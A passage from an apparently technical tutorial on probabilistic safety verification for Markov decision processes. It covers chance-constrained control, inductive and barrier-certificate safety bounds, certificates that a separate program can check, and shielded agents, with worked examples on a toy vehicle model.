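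Take "at the edge on two consecutive timesteps within three steps" under the cautious policy. The ordinary state already shows whether the vehicle is at the edge now, so the memory only needs to hold whether the event has happened yet. Once it has, the vehicle's position no longer matters for the question, and a single absorbing state "done" can replace all three positions. That leaves four states. The only row that changes is the one for the edge, where the 0.35 that used to stay at the edge now goes to "done". The vectors are:

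| Timestep | Centre | Edge | Off | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.8395 | 0.087 | 0.007 | 0.0665 |

The answer is 0.0665. Adding the path probabilities gives the same result, since "centre, edge, edge" has probability 0.035 and "centre, centre, edge, edge" has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.0315.

Adding memory makes the model larger. With $m$ states and $q$ memory values there are up to $mq$ combined states, although many may be unreachable or safe to merge, as here. The work per step grows by a factor of at most $q$, not $q^2$, because the memory changes by a fixed rule and each row of the matrix has no more nonzero entries than before. The main concern is how large $q$ has to be. Counting visits up to a limit of $r$ takes $r + 1$ values, while checking whether an agent has visited each of 20 places,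 in any order, takes $2^{20}$, or about a million. In principle, the method can answer any question about a path of fixed length, since the memory could hold the whole path, but that brings back the long list of paths that the vectors were meant to replace.

### Limits on the risk over a whole run

Absorbing states have a drawback when the agent's later behaviour still matters. A vehicle that leaves the road and comes back goes on using fuel, and a model in which it never comes back gets the fuel wrong. The solution is a memory component with two values, a flag for "has been unsafe", added to the original model. For the cautious vehicle there are five combined states, because a vehicle that is off the road always has the flag set. At timestep 3 the probabilities are:

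| | Centre | Edge | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never unsafe | 0.858 | 0.13075 | – |
| Has been unsafe | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.00875 |

The second row sums to the exact risk, 0.01125, and the column sums give the unmodified $d_3$. A flag also works when the unsafe set changes from one timestep to the next, as with a junction that is dangerous only when the light is red.

Flags are useful in control problems where a policy must keep the cost low and also keep the risk over the whole run below a limit, which engineers call a joint chance constraint. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) instead require the sum of the per-step risks to stay below the limit. By the ordering above, any policy that meets this stricter constraint also meets the original one. The sum has the same form as a total cost, so the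 usual backward pass can choose the actions after a fixed penalty for each unsafe timestep is added to the cost.

Their method errs on the safe side, and the question is by how much. They tested it on a path-planning problem with obstacles, 50 steps and a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and estimated the true failure rate from 10,000 simulated runs:

| Limit on the risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
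| Sum of per-step risks | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Simulated failure rate | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The sum is close to the simulated rate for the limits of 10% and 1%. The simulated rate for the strictest limit rests on about six failures, too few to say much about the gap. Ono and colleagues also cite an estimate that the gap is of the order of the square of the limit, which would make it negligible for small risks, but this assumes that failures at different timesteps are independent. They aren't in the road example, because a vehicle that leaves the road stays off it for two timesteps on average. Over 20 steps the sum is therefore almost twice the exact risk, and making the excursions rarer wouldn't bring that ratio down to 1. The cautious policy's true risk over 20 steps is 11.8%, but its sum is 23.3%, so it would fail a limit of 15% if judged by the sum.

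Adding the flag makes the limit exact. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues start the flag at 1 if the first state is safe and set it to 0 permanently at the first unsafe state, so its expected value at the end is the probability that the whole run was safe. They note that adding the flag amounts to combining the model with an automaton. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same method for reaching a target as well as staying within a safe set.

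The agent now incurs the penalty once per unsafe run instead of once per unsafe timestep, which can reverse the ranking of two policies. In an example from Schmid and colleagues, one policy becomes unsafe at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, while the other becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The first policy is safer, but its per-step risks add up to 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the second. If the two perform equally well apart from safety, penalizing the sum favors the second, however large the penalty.

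In their simulations the gain depended heavily on the limit. They steered a vehicle through a region where the cheapest states were unsafe:

| Required probability of a safe run | Cost, sum of per-step risks | Cost, flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| 0.1 | 4,113 | 1,522 |

For the second row, they also tried a mixture that kept the penalty per timestep but measured the resulting risk exactly. Its cost was 3,330, so less than a third of the saving came from measuring the risk better, and the rest came from choosing the actions differently. Few designers would accept a vehicle that is safe in one run out of ten. In a different layout, where both policies were safe with probability 0.9, the gain from the flag was much smaller, with a cost of 7,260 against 7,580 for the mixture. A fishery with a 75% chance of keeping its stock above a threshold for 100 timesteps is a more natural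 case of moderate risk. No policy for the fishery met the limit on the sum. When Schmid and colleagues kept the penalty per timestep but measured the risk exactly, the catch was 121.69 units, against 130.13 with the flag.

The flag also changes what the best policy does after a failure. Once a run counts as unsafe, further danger adds no penalty, so the vehicle in Schmid and colleagues' first simulation carries on through the restricted area, whereas a policy with a penalty per timestep would hurry out. The optimal policy may even seek out a failure if unsafe runs score well on the objective. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial". These policies still solve the problem as stated, because the limit allows a certain share of unsafe runs and the policy uses that share where it improves the objective most.

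The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues changes the problem so that only the costs of safe runs count. In its small example with a single decision, one action costs nothing and always ends unsafely, while the other costs 1 and ends safely half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the best policy under the usual objective takes the second action only half the time, because taking the first action otherwise lowers the expected cost. When the costs of unsafe runs don't count, the agent can take the second action every time and end safely 50% of the time. In a simulated delivery task with a required success probability of 0.6, the average cost of successful runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7. Leaving out the cost of unsafe runs requires each run's total cost at its end. The position and the flag don't contain this, so the state also records the cost so far.

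### Totals, quantiles and single runs

Without such a record, the occupancy vectors give the expected value of a total but not its spread. In the coin example, both agents spend an expected 5 of the 10 timesteps in B. The variance of the number of timesteps in B is 2.5 for the agent that follows the coin and 25 for the agent that never moves, since the latter spends either 0 or 10 timesteps there. The 90% quantile, the smallest number that the total is at or below with probability at least 0.9, is 7 for the first agent and 10 for the second.

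Recording the running total in the state restores this information. For the cautious vehicle, let the memory count the timesteps at the edge. After three steps the mass on each value of the count is:

| Timesteps at the edge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.729 | 0.1985 | 0.06025 | 0.01225 |

The mean is 0.35575, the same as the plain vectors give (0.1 + 0.125 + 0.13075). Computing the variance of about 0.423 and the 95% quantile of 2 requires the count. Tracking a count takes little computation because it has at most $n + 1$ values after $n$ steps. If the costs are arbitrary real numbers, almost every path can have its own total. For continuous costs, Schmid and colleagues therefore divide the range of possible totals into intervals and bound the resulting error in the safety of the policy.

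There is one measure of spread that doesn't need the record. The entropic risk measure of a total cost $Z$ is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big],$$

where a larger $\beta > 0$ gives more weight to bad outcomes, and $\beta$ close to 0 gives nearly the plain mean. The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per step. It is therefore enough to multiply the entry for each state by $e^{\beta \times \text{cost}}$ at every update, and take the sum of the entries at the end. For the count of edge timesteps and $\beta = 1$, this gives $\ln 1.9598$, or about 0.673, the same as the table does.

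The problem is harder when a run's score isn't a sum of per-step costs. Suppose again that the score is the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each state, so that a lower score means a more even spread. Both policies in the coin example have an expected occupancy of (1/2, 1/2), which scores 0.5. Over a single ten-timestep run, however, the agent that never moves always scores 1, and the agent that follows the coin scores 0.55 on average. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) looks for policies with the best expected score over a single run. It proves that in some problems a policy with memory beats every policy based only on state and timestep, and that a policy based on state and timestep can beat every stationary policy. Memory helps a robot spread its time evenly across rooms, for example,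 because the robot can keep track of which rooms it has neglected.

Santos and colleagues again enlarge the state, this time by adding the discounted record of the run so far. To keep the problem finite, they cut the run off after $H$ steps. This lowers the policy's quality by at most $8L\gamma^H$, where $L$ limits how fast the score can change with the record. With $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, 64 steps bring this bound below 0.01. The main difficulty is the number of possible records. Without discounting, the order of the visits doesn't matter, and a three-state model has at most 78 different records after ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each timestep has its own weight and two different paths never have the same record, so the cautious vehicle has 4,410 records, one for every path. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search instead of computing a vector over all records. It samples possible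 futures from the agent's current situation and uses them to pick the next action.

Santos and colleagues (2026) combine single-run scores with the entropic risk measure. Their example is a robot that should explore three rooms evenly, but getting into the third room may damage it beyond repair. A policy that tries the third room does better for small $\beta$. One that alternates between the two safe rooms does better for large $\beta$, because its score is the same in every run. The shortcut for the entropic risk measure doesn't work here because the exponential of this score doesn't split into one factor per step, so the robot's state has to include the record of its visits.

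## Proving a safety bound by induction over timesteps

Once the unsafe states are absorbing, the risk over $n$ steps is the probability mass on $U$ at timestep $n$, which we can compute for one known policy. We often need a more general bound, such as one that holds for every policy the agent might follow, for every horizon, or for a model too large to compute with. Induction over timesteps can give such a bound. We find a quantity that shrinks by at most a small factor in one step, whatever the agent does, and apply that fact $n$ times.

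### The weighted mass

Give every state a weight $v(s)$, which is 0 for unsafe states and between 0 and 1 for safe ones. The weight is a rough score of how good the agent's prospects are from that state. Then look for a constant $c \ge 0$ such that, for every safe state $s$ and every action $a$ that the agent may take there,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s') \;\ge\; c\,v(s).$$

The left side is the expected weight after one step. Now let $W_t = \sum_s \tilde d_t(s)\,v(s)$ be the weighted mass at timestep $t$, and let $x_t(s,a)$ again be the probability that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at timestep $t$, this time in the model with absorbing unsafe states. By the general update rule,

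$$W_{t+1} = \sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a) \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s,a,s')\,v(s') \;\ge\; c \sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,v(s) = c\,W_t.$$

For a safe state, the inequality is the condition above. For an unsafe state both sides are 0, because the agent stays where it is and the weight there is 0. By induction, $W_n \ge c^n W_0$. No weight is larger than 1, so the mass on the safe states at timestep $n$ is at least $W_n$, and therefore

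$$\Pr(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; c^n\,W_0.$$

If the agent starts in a known state $s_0$, then $W_0 = v(s_0)$.

This proof depends on the policy only through the numbers $x_t(s,a)$, which are never negative. A policy that randomises, changes with time or depends on history spreads the mass differently over the state-action pairs, but the check holds for every pair, so it also holds for every such mixture. The vehicle model therefore needs only four checks if all its actions are allowed, whatever the horizon. The theorem of Scarbro and colleagues on shielded agents has the same form, with $c = 1-\lambda$ for a risk threshold $\lambda$.

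### Three sets of weights for the cautious vehicle

The simplest choice gives both safe states weight 1. Going slow in the centre then keeps the expected weight at 1, and correcting at the edge lowers it to 0.95, so $c = 0.95$. Over 30 steps the vehicle stays on the road with probability at least $0.95^{30}$, or about 0.215, so the risk of leaving the road is at most about 0.785. The exact risk is about 0.176.

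The bound is so loose because it charges the vehicle a 5% risk at every step, although a cautious vehicle in the centre can't leave the road on the next step. Lowering the weight of the edge corrects for this. With weights (1, 0.93, 0), the two checks are

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.93 = 0.993, \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.93}{0.93} \approx 0.9952.$$

We take the smaller of the two numbers, so $c = 0.993$. Moving to the edge now reduces the weight slightly, and returning to the centre restores it.

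| Weights (centre, edge, off) | $c$ | Bound on the 30-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.785 |
| (1, 0.93, 0) | 0.993 | 0.190 |
| (1, 0.9327, 0) | 0.99327 | 0.183 |

The first row has the advantage of covering more policies. Going fast in the centre also gives an expected weight of 0.95, so the bound of 0.785 holds for every driver who corrects at the edge, including the hurried one. No smaller bound holds for all of these drivers, because one who always goes fast in the centre and corrects at the edge has a risk of exactly $1 - 0.95^{30}$. With the weights (1, 0.93, 0), allowing "fast" would lower $c$ from 0.993 to 0.9325.

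If the vehicle may take any action in the table, the weights (1, 0.76, 0) give $c = 0.89$, so every policy stays on the road for ten steps with probability at least 0.312. For the worst policy, fast-and-continue, the exact probability is 0.349.

### Finding the weights

The condition on the weights multiplies $c$ by the unknown $v(s)$, so the problem is not linear in $c$ and $v$ together. For a fixed $c$, it is a linear program that maximises $\sum_s d_0(s)\,v(s)$ subject to one inequality for each safe state and allowed action, with $v$ zero on $U$ and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. Setting every weight to zero satisfies the inequalities, so the program always has a solution, though the solution may be useless.

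For the cautious vehicle, we can find the largest feasible $c$ by repeatedly halving an interval. With $c = 0.993$ and a weight of 1 in the centre, the check in the centre requires an edge weight of at least 0.93, and the check at the edge requires at most $0.6/0.643$, or about 0.933, so a narrow range of weights works. With $c = 0.994$, the edge weight would have to be at least 0.94 and at most 0.932, which is impossible, so the program returns only zeros. The search converges to $c \approx 0.99327$, which is the largest eigenvalue of the part of the cautious policy's matrix that covers the safe states. The best weights are the matching eigenvector.

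The largest $c$ doesn't always give the best bound, because the starting weight also matters. For a vehicle that starts at the edge, the weights (1, 0.93, 0) guarantee a one-step safety probability of at least 0.993 × 0.93, or about 0.923, while the weights (1, 1, 0) guarantee 0.95, which is exact. From two steps onwards, the first set of weights gives the better bound. For a given horizon, the search should therefore compare $c^n W_0$ for different values of $c$. It is convenient to then round the weights to a few decimals and recompute $c$ as the smallest ratio over all the checks, which gives a valid pair however crude the search was.

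Weights that change with time remove the slack altogether. Set $v_n$ to 1 on the safe states and 0 on $U$, and work backwards:

$$v_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}(s') \quad \text{for safe } s, \qquad v_t(s) = 0 \quad \text{for } s \in U.$$

By construction the weighted mass never shrinks, so $c = 1$ at every step, and $v_0(s)$ is exactly the probability of staying safe under the worst policy. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, use the version for the best policy, with a maximum over actions in place of the minimum. For the cautious vehicle and $n = 3$ there is nothing to minimise, and the weights are:

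| Timestep | Centre | Edge | Edge divided by centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.9325 | 0.937 |
| 0 | 0.98875 | 0.923375 | 0.934 |

The entry 0.98875 is 1 minus the exact three-step risk of 0.01125. The ratio in the last column approaches 0.9327, so a few steps of the recursion also give good fixed weights.

An analyst who can run this recursion may not need a bound. Fixed weights are useful when the state space is continuous or very large, when the claim must cover many horizons, or when someone else has to check the result.

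Fixed weights can also show how loose a bound is. If $C$ is the largest of the ratios instead of the smallest, the same induction gives $W_n \le C^n W_0$. Dividing $C^n W_0$ by the smallest weight of a safe state gives an upper limit on the probability of staying safe. With the weights (1, 0.9327, 0), the two bounds place the 30-step risk between 0.124 and 0.183. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) derives upper limits on safety for continuous state spaces, where the usual methods give only lower ones.

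### Adding a fixed amount of risk per step

The older form of the argument adds where the one above multiplies. Give each state a danger score $b(s) \ge 0$ that is 1 on $U$, and find a constant $\beta \ge 0$ such that the expected score rises by at most $\beta$ in one step, from every safe state and under every allowed action:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,b(s') \;\le\; b(s) + \beta.$$

The expected score after $n$ steps is then at most $b(s_0) + n\beta$. Since the score is 1 on $U$ and never negative, the mass on $U$ can't be larger than the expected score, so

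$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; b(s_0) + n\beta.$$

For the cautious vehicle, scoring both safe states 0 gives $\beta = 0.05$, and the 30-step bound is 1.5, which says nothing. The best scores are 0 for the centre and 1/15 for the edge. Both checks then hold with equality for $\beta = 1/150$. For a start in the centre, the three figures are:

| Steps | Exact risk | Multiplicative bound | Additive bound |
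|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| 150 | 0.633 | 0.637 | 1.000 |

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) treats both forms as cases of one condition, in which the expected score after one step is at most $b(s)/\alpha + \beta$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the additive bound. Setting $\alpha = 1/(1-\beta)$, with $v = 1 - b$ and $c = 1-\beta$, gives the multiplicative bound $1 - c^n v(s_0)$. In terms of the danger score, the multiplicative condition lets the expected score rise by at most $\beta\,(1-b(s))$. This is stricter than the additive condition with the same $\beta$, especially in states that are already dangerous, so it yields a better bound.

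Their proof works backwards in time over functions of the state, while the one above works forwards over vectors. The identity between forward and backward passes links the two. Their proof also shows that existing methods are stricter than necessary in requiring $1 - \alpha + \alpha\beta \ge 0$, because the proof uses this condition only for the unsafe states. Chen and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition on the score in those states, where the score is often well above 1 in a continuous model. The bounds became tighter in one of their two numerical examples and stayed the same in the other.

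A single constant has to cover every safe state, whichever form an analyst uses. Laurenti and Lahijanian measured the effect of this requirement on the additive form. In their test, a point starts between −0.25 and 0.25 on a line and moves at each of ten steps by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.1. It is safe between −1 and 1.

| Method | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
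|---|---|
| Score 0 on all safe states | 0 |
| Polynomial score, degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial score, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial score, degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural network as the score | 0.802 |
| Grid with cells of width 0.1 | 0.751 |
| Grid with cells of width 0.02 | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The first method fails because a point at the boundary has about a one-half chance of crossing it on the next step. That alone makes $\beta$ about 0.5, even though few runs come near the boundary. More flexible scores help up to a point, but degree 16 gives the same result as degree 12, which suggests that the uniform $\beta$ limits them. The grid methods take the worst case within each cell and then run the backward recursion, so each cell has its own risk at each timestep. They approach the true value as the cells shrink, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number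 of dimensions.

### Supermartingales and barrier certificates

The additive bound comes from the theory of supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. If $\beta = 0$, the danger score of the agent's current state is a supermartingale. By Doob's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $g$ ever reaches a level $\delta$ with probability at most $g/\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the starting score $b(s_0)$ bounds the risk over any horizon.

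*Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) quotes a more practical version from Kushner's 1967 book, in which the condition that the score not rise in expectation has to hold only at states where the score is below $\delta$. This weaker condition is enough for the same reason that an analyst can make unsafe states absorbing.

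Control engineers call such a score a barrier certificate, because its level at the unsafe set separates that set from the starting states. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) developed these certificates for worst-case and random disturbances in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. Recent work still cites that paper, including *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025). According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), the first stochastic certificates covered an unlimited horizon. Such a guarantee is hard to obtain because many systems eventually fail, so Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012) allowed the expected score to grow by a fixed amount per step. This kind of score is called a "c-martingale", where $c$ is the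 constant written $\beta$ here. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses it in discrete time and derives the additive bound above.

A score that grows can still be turned into a supermartingale. In the additive case, adding the remaining growth gives $b(S_t) + \beta(n-t)$, which never rises in expectation, starts at $b(s_0) + n\beta$, and is at least 1 whenever the agent is unsafe. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) similarly shifts and scales the score when the growth also has a multiplicative part. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) lets the permitted growth depend on the state, as the multiplicative form does, and reports tighter bounds in practice than an earlier method based on exponential functions.

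Searches for a barrier certificate in a continuous space usually restrict the score to polynomials so that a solver can handle the conditions. These conditions still contain a product of unknowns, so Chen and colleagues have to fix $\alpha$ before each search, just as the linear program for the vehicle needs a fixed $c$.

### True claims that fail the one-step check

An induction can fail even though the claim is true. For the cautious vehicle starting in the centre, the probability of still being on the road never falls by more than 0.7% in one step. But a proof using the weights (1, 1, 0) fails the check at the edge, because a vector with all its mass there would lose 5% in the next step. This vector never occurs in a run that starts in the centre, but the claim does not rule it out.

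The remedy is to prove a stronger claim. One way is to lower the weight of the edge, so that the weighted mass depends on how much of the probability is there. Another is to show that the vector stays in a permitted set, in which at most 13.5% of the mass still on the road is at the edge. If the vector is in this set at one timestep, it is also in the set at the next, because the edge's share is then at most $(0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.135)/(1 - 0.05 \times 0.135)$, or about 0.1347. The loss per step is therefore at most 5% of 13.5%, or 0.675%, and the 30-step bound is 0.184.

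Akshay and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. An agent in A moves to B, an agent in B moves to C, and an agent in C stays there or moves to A with probability 1/2 each. If the agent starts in each state with probability 1/3, the probability of C is at least 1/4 at every timestep. Induction on this bound alone fails, because the vector (3/4, 0, 1/4) satisfies it but gives C a probability of only 1/8 one step later. The induction works if we add the claim that the probability of A is never more than 1/2. The next probability of A is half that of C, so it is at most 1/2. The next probability of C is all of B's plus half of C's, which is at least half of their combined probability. Since A has at most 1/2, B and C together have at least 1/2, so the next probability of C is at least 1/4.

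Checking several steps at once can also tighten the bound. With weights (1, 1, 0), the cautious vehicle keeps at least 0.9325 of its weight over any two steps, and applying this 15 times lowers the 30-step bound from 0.785 to 0.649. Checks over ten steps lower it to 0.319. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) develops this idea for continuous systems. It also develops a second method, which uses a chain of different scores for the first few steps, the last of which has to work from then on. Both methods can succeed with simpler functions than a single one-step certificate needs, but they don't always. For one system, the paper's search for a cubic certificate that looked up to four steps ahead found none.

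### Long horizons, and safety for ever

When $c$ is below 1, the guarantee $c^n W_0$ goes to zero as the horizon grows. It halves about every 14 steps with $c = 0.95$, and about every 99 with $c = 0.993$. To guarantee 99% safety over 1,000 steps, $c$ must be at least 0.99999, which allows a loss of about one part in 100,000 per step.

The cautious vehicle's probability of staying on the road does decay. From either safe state, it stays on the road for two steps with probability at most 0.995, and so for $n$ steps with probability at most $0.995^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$. Tkachev and Abate prove more generally that if the probability of staying safe for $m$ steps is at most $\rho < 1$ from every state, then the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is at most $\rho^{\lfloor n/m \rfloor}$.

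A nonzero guarantee for all time therefore needs $c = 1$, which is possible only if there is a set of safe states that the agent never leaves. To see why, take any weights that pass the check with $c = 1$ and are not all zero, and let $M$ be the largest of them. From a state with weight $M$, the expected next weight is at least $M$. No state has a higher weight, so every possible next state must also have weight $M$. The agent therefore can't leave the set of states with weight $M$ under any allowed action, and all of them are safe because unsafe states have weight 0. The proof for continuous systems in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) also starts from the states with the best prospects.

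Suppose the road has a parking place. A cautious vehicle in the centre now parks with probability 0.02, stays in the centre with probability 0.88 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. Once parked, it stays parked. The weights 13/18 for the centre, 12/18 for the edge, 1 for "parked" and 0 for "off" pass the check with $c = 1$:

$$0.88 \times \tfrac{13}{18} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{12}{18} + 0.02 = \tfrac{13}{18}, \qquad 0.6 \times \tfrac{13}{18} + 0.35 \times \tfrac{12}{18} = \tfrac{12}{18}.$$

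So a vehicle that starts in the centre has a probability of at least 13/18, or about 0.722, of never leaving the road. This bound is exact, because every vehicle eventually either parks or leaves the road. In general, as Laurenti and Lahijanian note, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching such a set while still safe. A poor choice of weights can give a much weaker bound. For example, giving weight 1 to all three safe states again yields $c = 0.95$, and a bound that decays to zero.

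For some policy to stay safe for ever, it is enough that each state in the set has at least one action that keeps the agent inside. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) calls such a set weakly absorbing. The theorems for continuous spaces, including the one in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), also require the safe set to be compact, which in ordinary spaces means closed and bounded. The result is false without a condition of this kind. One counterexample, which can't occur in a finite model, is an endless row of safe states where the agent fails with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, and otherwise moves one place along. The agent survives for ever with probability about 0.58, although it risks failure at every step and no set of states keeps it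 completely safe.

Guarantees for all time are also fragile. Tkachev and Abate modify a process so that at each step, with a small probability $\delta$, it jumps to a random place that may be unsafe. The probability of staying safe forever then drops to zero from every start, however small $\delta$ is. Over $n$ steps, the same change lowers the probability of staying safe by at most $n\delta$. If a parked vehicle has a one-in-a-million chance per step of being pushed off the road, the guarantee of 0.722 no longer holds for all time, but the guarantee over 10,000 steps falls by at most 0.01.

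### Certificates that a separate program can check

Checking a set of weights takes less work than finding it, so one program can find the weights and another can check them. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, apply this approach to MDP verification software, which can contain bugs and rounding errors. Their certificates cover unlimited horizons and arbitrary finite MDPs.

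For the risk under the worst policy, the certificate is a vector $x$ with one entry between 0 and 1 per state. Define an operator $B$ by $B(x)(s) = 1$ for unsafe states and

$$B(x)(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x(s') \quad \text{for safe states.}$$

If $B(x) \le x$ in every entry, then $x(s)$ is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching $U$ from $s$, under any policy. The proof is another induction over the number of steps, where $r_n$ is the vector of worst-case risks over $n$ steps. The initial vector $r_0$ is 1 on $U$ and 0 elsewhere, which is at most $x$, and $r_{n+1} = B(r_n)$. Larger inputs to $B$ never give smaller outputs, so $r_n \le x$ implies $r_{n+1} = B(r_n) \le B(x) \le x$. Chatterjee and colleagues get the same result from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which implies that the smallest vector with $B(x) = x$ is also the smallest with $B(x) \le x$. In terms of weights,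 $x = 1 - v$ and $c = 1$.

For the vehicle with a parking place, the certificate is 5/18 for the centre, 6/18 for the edge, 0 for "parked" and 1 for "off". If we round the first two entries up to 0.278 and 0.334, both are still true upper bounds on the risk, but the certificate is no longer inductive, because the check in the centre gives 0.88 × 0.278 + 0.1 × 0.334 = 0.27804, which is more than 0.278.

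Ordinary floating-point arithmetic causes the same trouble on a large scale. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce it by rounding in the safe direction, or by moving only part of the way from $x$ to $B(x)$ at each iteration. The partial steps eventually make the sequence strictly monotonic and leave room for small errors. A checker then tests the final vector in exact rational arithmetic. They proved the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated the checker from that proof. They also extended the model checker Storm to produce certificates, which they used to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. Failed checks helped them find bugs in their own code during development.

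The reversed inequality $x \le B(x)$ is not enough to prove that $x$ is a lower bound on the risk. A vector of ones always satisfies it, even for the parked vehicle, whose true risk is 0, because the vehicle stays in the same state and the inequality only compares its entry with itself. The certificate must therefore also contain a ranking function, which gives each state a number of steps within which $U$ is reachable. The parked vehicle has no finite rank, so its entry in $x$ must be 0. For the worst policy, the ranks may count only actions that do not lower the expected value of $x$, since otherwise the agent could appear to be at risk through actions that it would never take.

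## A published proof step by step: agents restricted by a shield

A set of weights gives a safety bound for every policy, as long as every action passes the one-step check. If a few actions fail, an engineer can use a shield to block them while the agent runs. The shield allows only actions whose estimated risk is at most a threshold $\lambda$, and the agent, often trained by reinforcement learning, chooses freely among them. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of a shielded agent by induction over its occupancy vectors.

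### The shield and the theorem

Let $r_k(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of visiting $U$ within $k$ steps from state $s$. If $s$ is itself unsafe, this is 1. The estimated risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sigma_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, r_k(s'),$$

and the shield allows $a$ if $\sigma_k(s,a) \le \lambda$. The number $k$ is the lookahead. The action itself takes one step, so the estimate covers $k+1$ steps in total. (The paper writes $n$ for the lookahead and $n'$ for the horizon of the safety claim, which are $k$ and $n$ here.)

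This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent will follow the safest possible policy after the current action, although the shield doesn't force it to.

For the vehicle and $k = 1$, the safest action in the centre has no risk on the next step, and the safest action at the edge has a risk of 0.05. Going fast in the centre therefore has an estimated risk of 0.7 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0625. The other estimates follow in the same way:

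| State | Action | $k = 0$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | slow | 0 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Centre | fast | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.096 |
| Edge | correct | 0.05 | 0.0675 | 0.102 |
| Edge | continue | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.257 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the shield blocks "continue" and allows the rest.

A stuck state is a safe state in which the shield allows no action. The theorem makes two assumptions: the starting state has an allowed action, and a shielded agent can't reach a stuck state. Under these assumptions, for every policy that obeys the shield,

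$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; 1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

For the vehicle with $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound over three steps is $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. The worst policy that obeys the shield goes fast in the centre and corrects at the edge, and its exact risk is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 0.1426.

### The proof in the appendix

The proof starts by making the unsafe states $U$ absorbing, so the risk over $n$ steps is the mass on $U$ at timestep $n$. The proof then uses two measures of how well the agent is doing.

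The proof uses two quantities. The first, $v_k(s) = 1 - r_k(s)$, is the highest probability of staying safe for $k$ steps from $s$. The shield allows an action if the expected value of $v_k$ after one step is at least $1-\lambda$. The second, $g(d)$, is the total mass that an occupancy vector $d$ puts on states with an allowed action.

Suppose the agent is in a state with an allowed action and obeys the shield. Whatever it picks, the expected $v_k$ one step later is at least $1-\lambda$. Multiplying by the probability of each such state and adding up gives

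$$\sum_{s} \tilde d_{t+1}(s)\, v_k(s) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\, g(\tilde d_t).$$

Mass that was somewhere else at timestep $t$ can only increase the left side, because $v_k$ is never negative.

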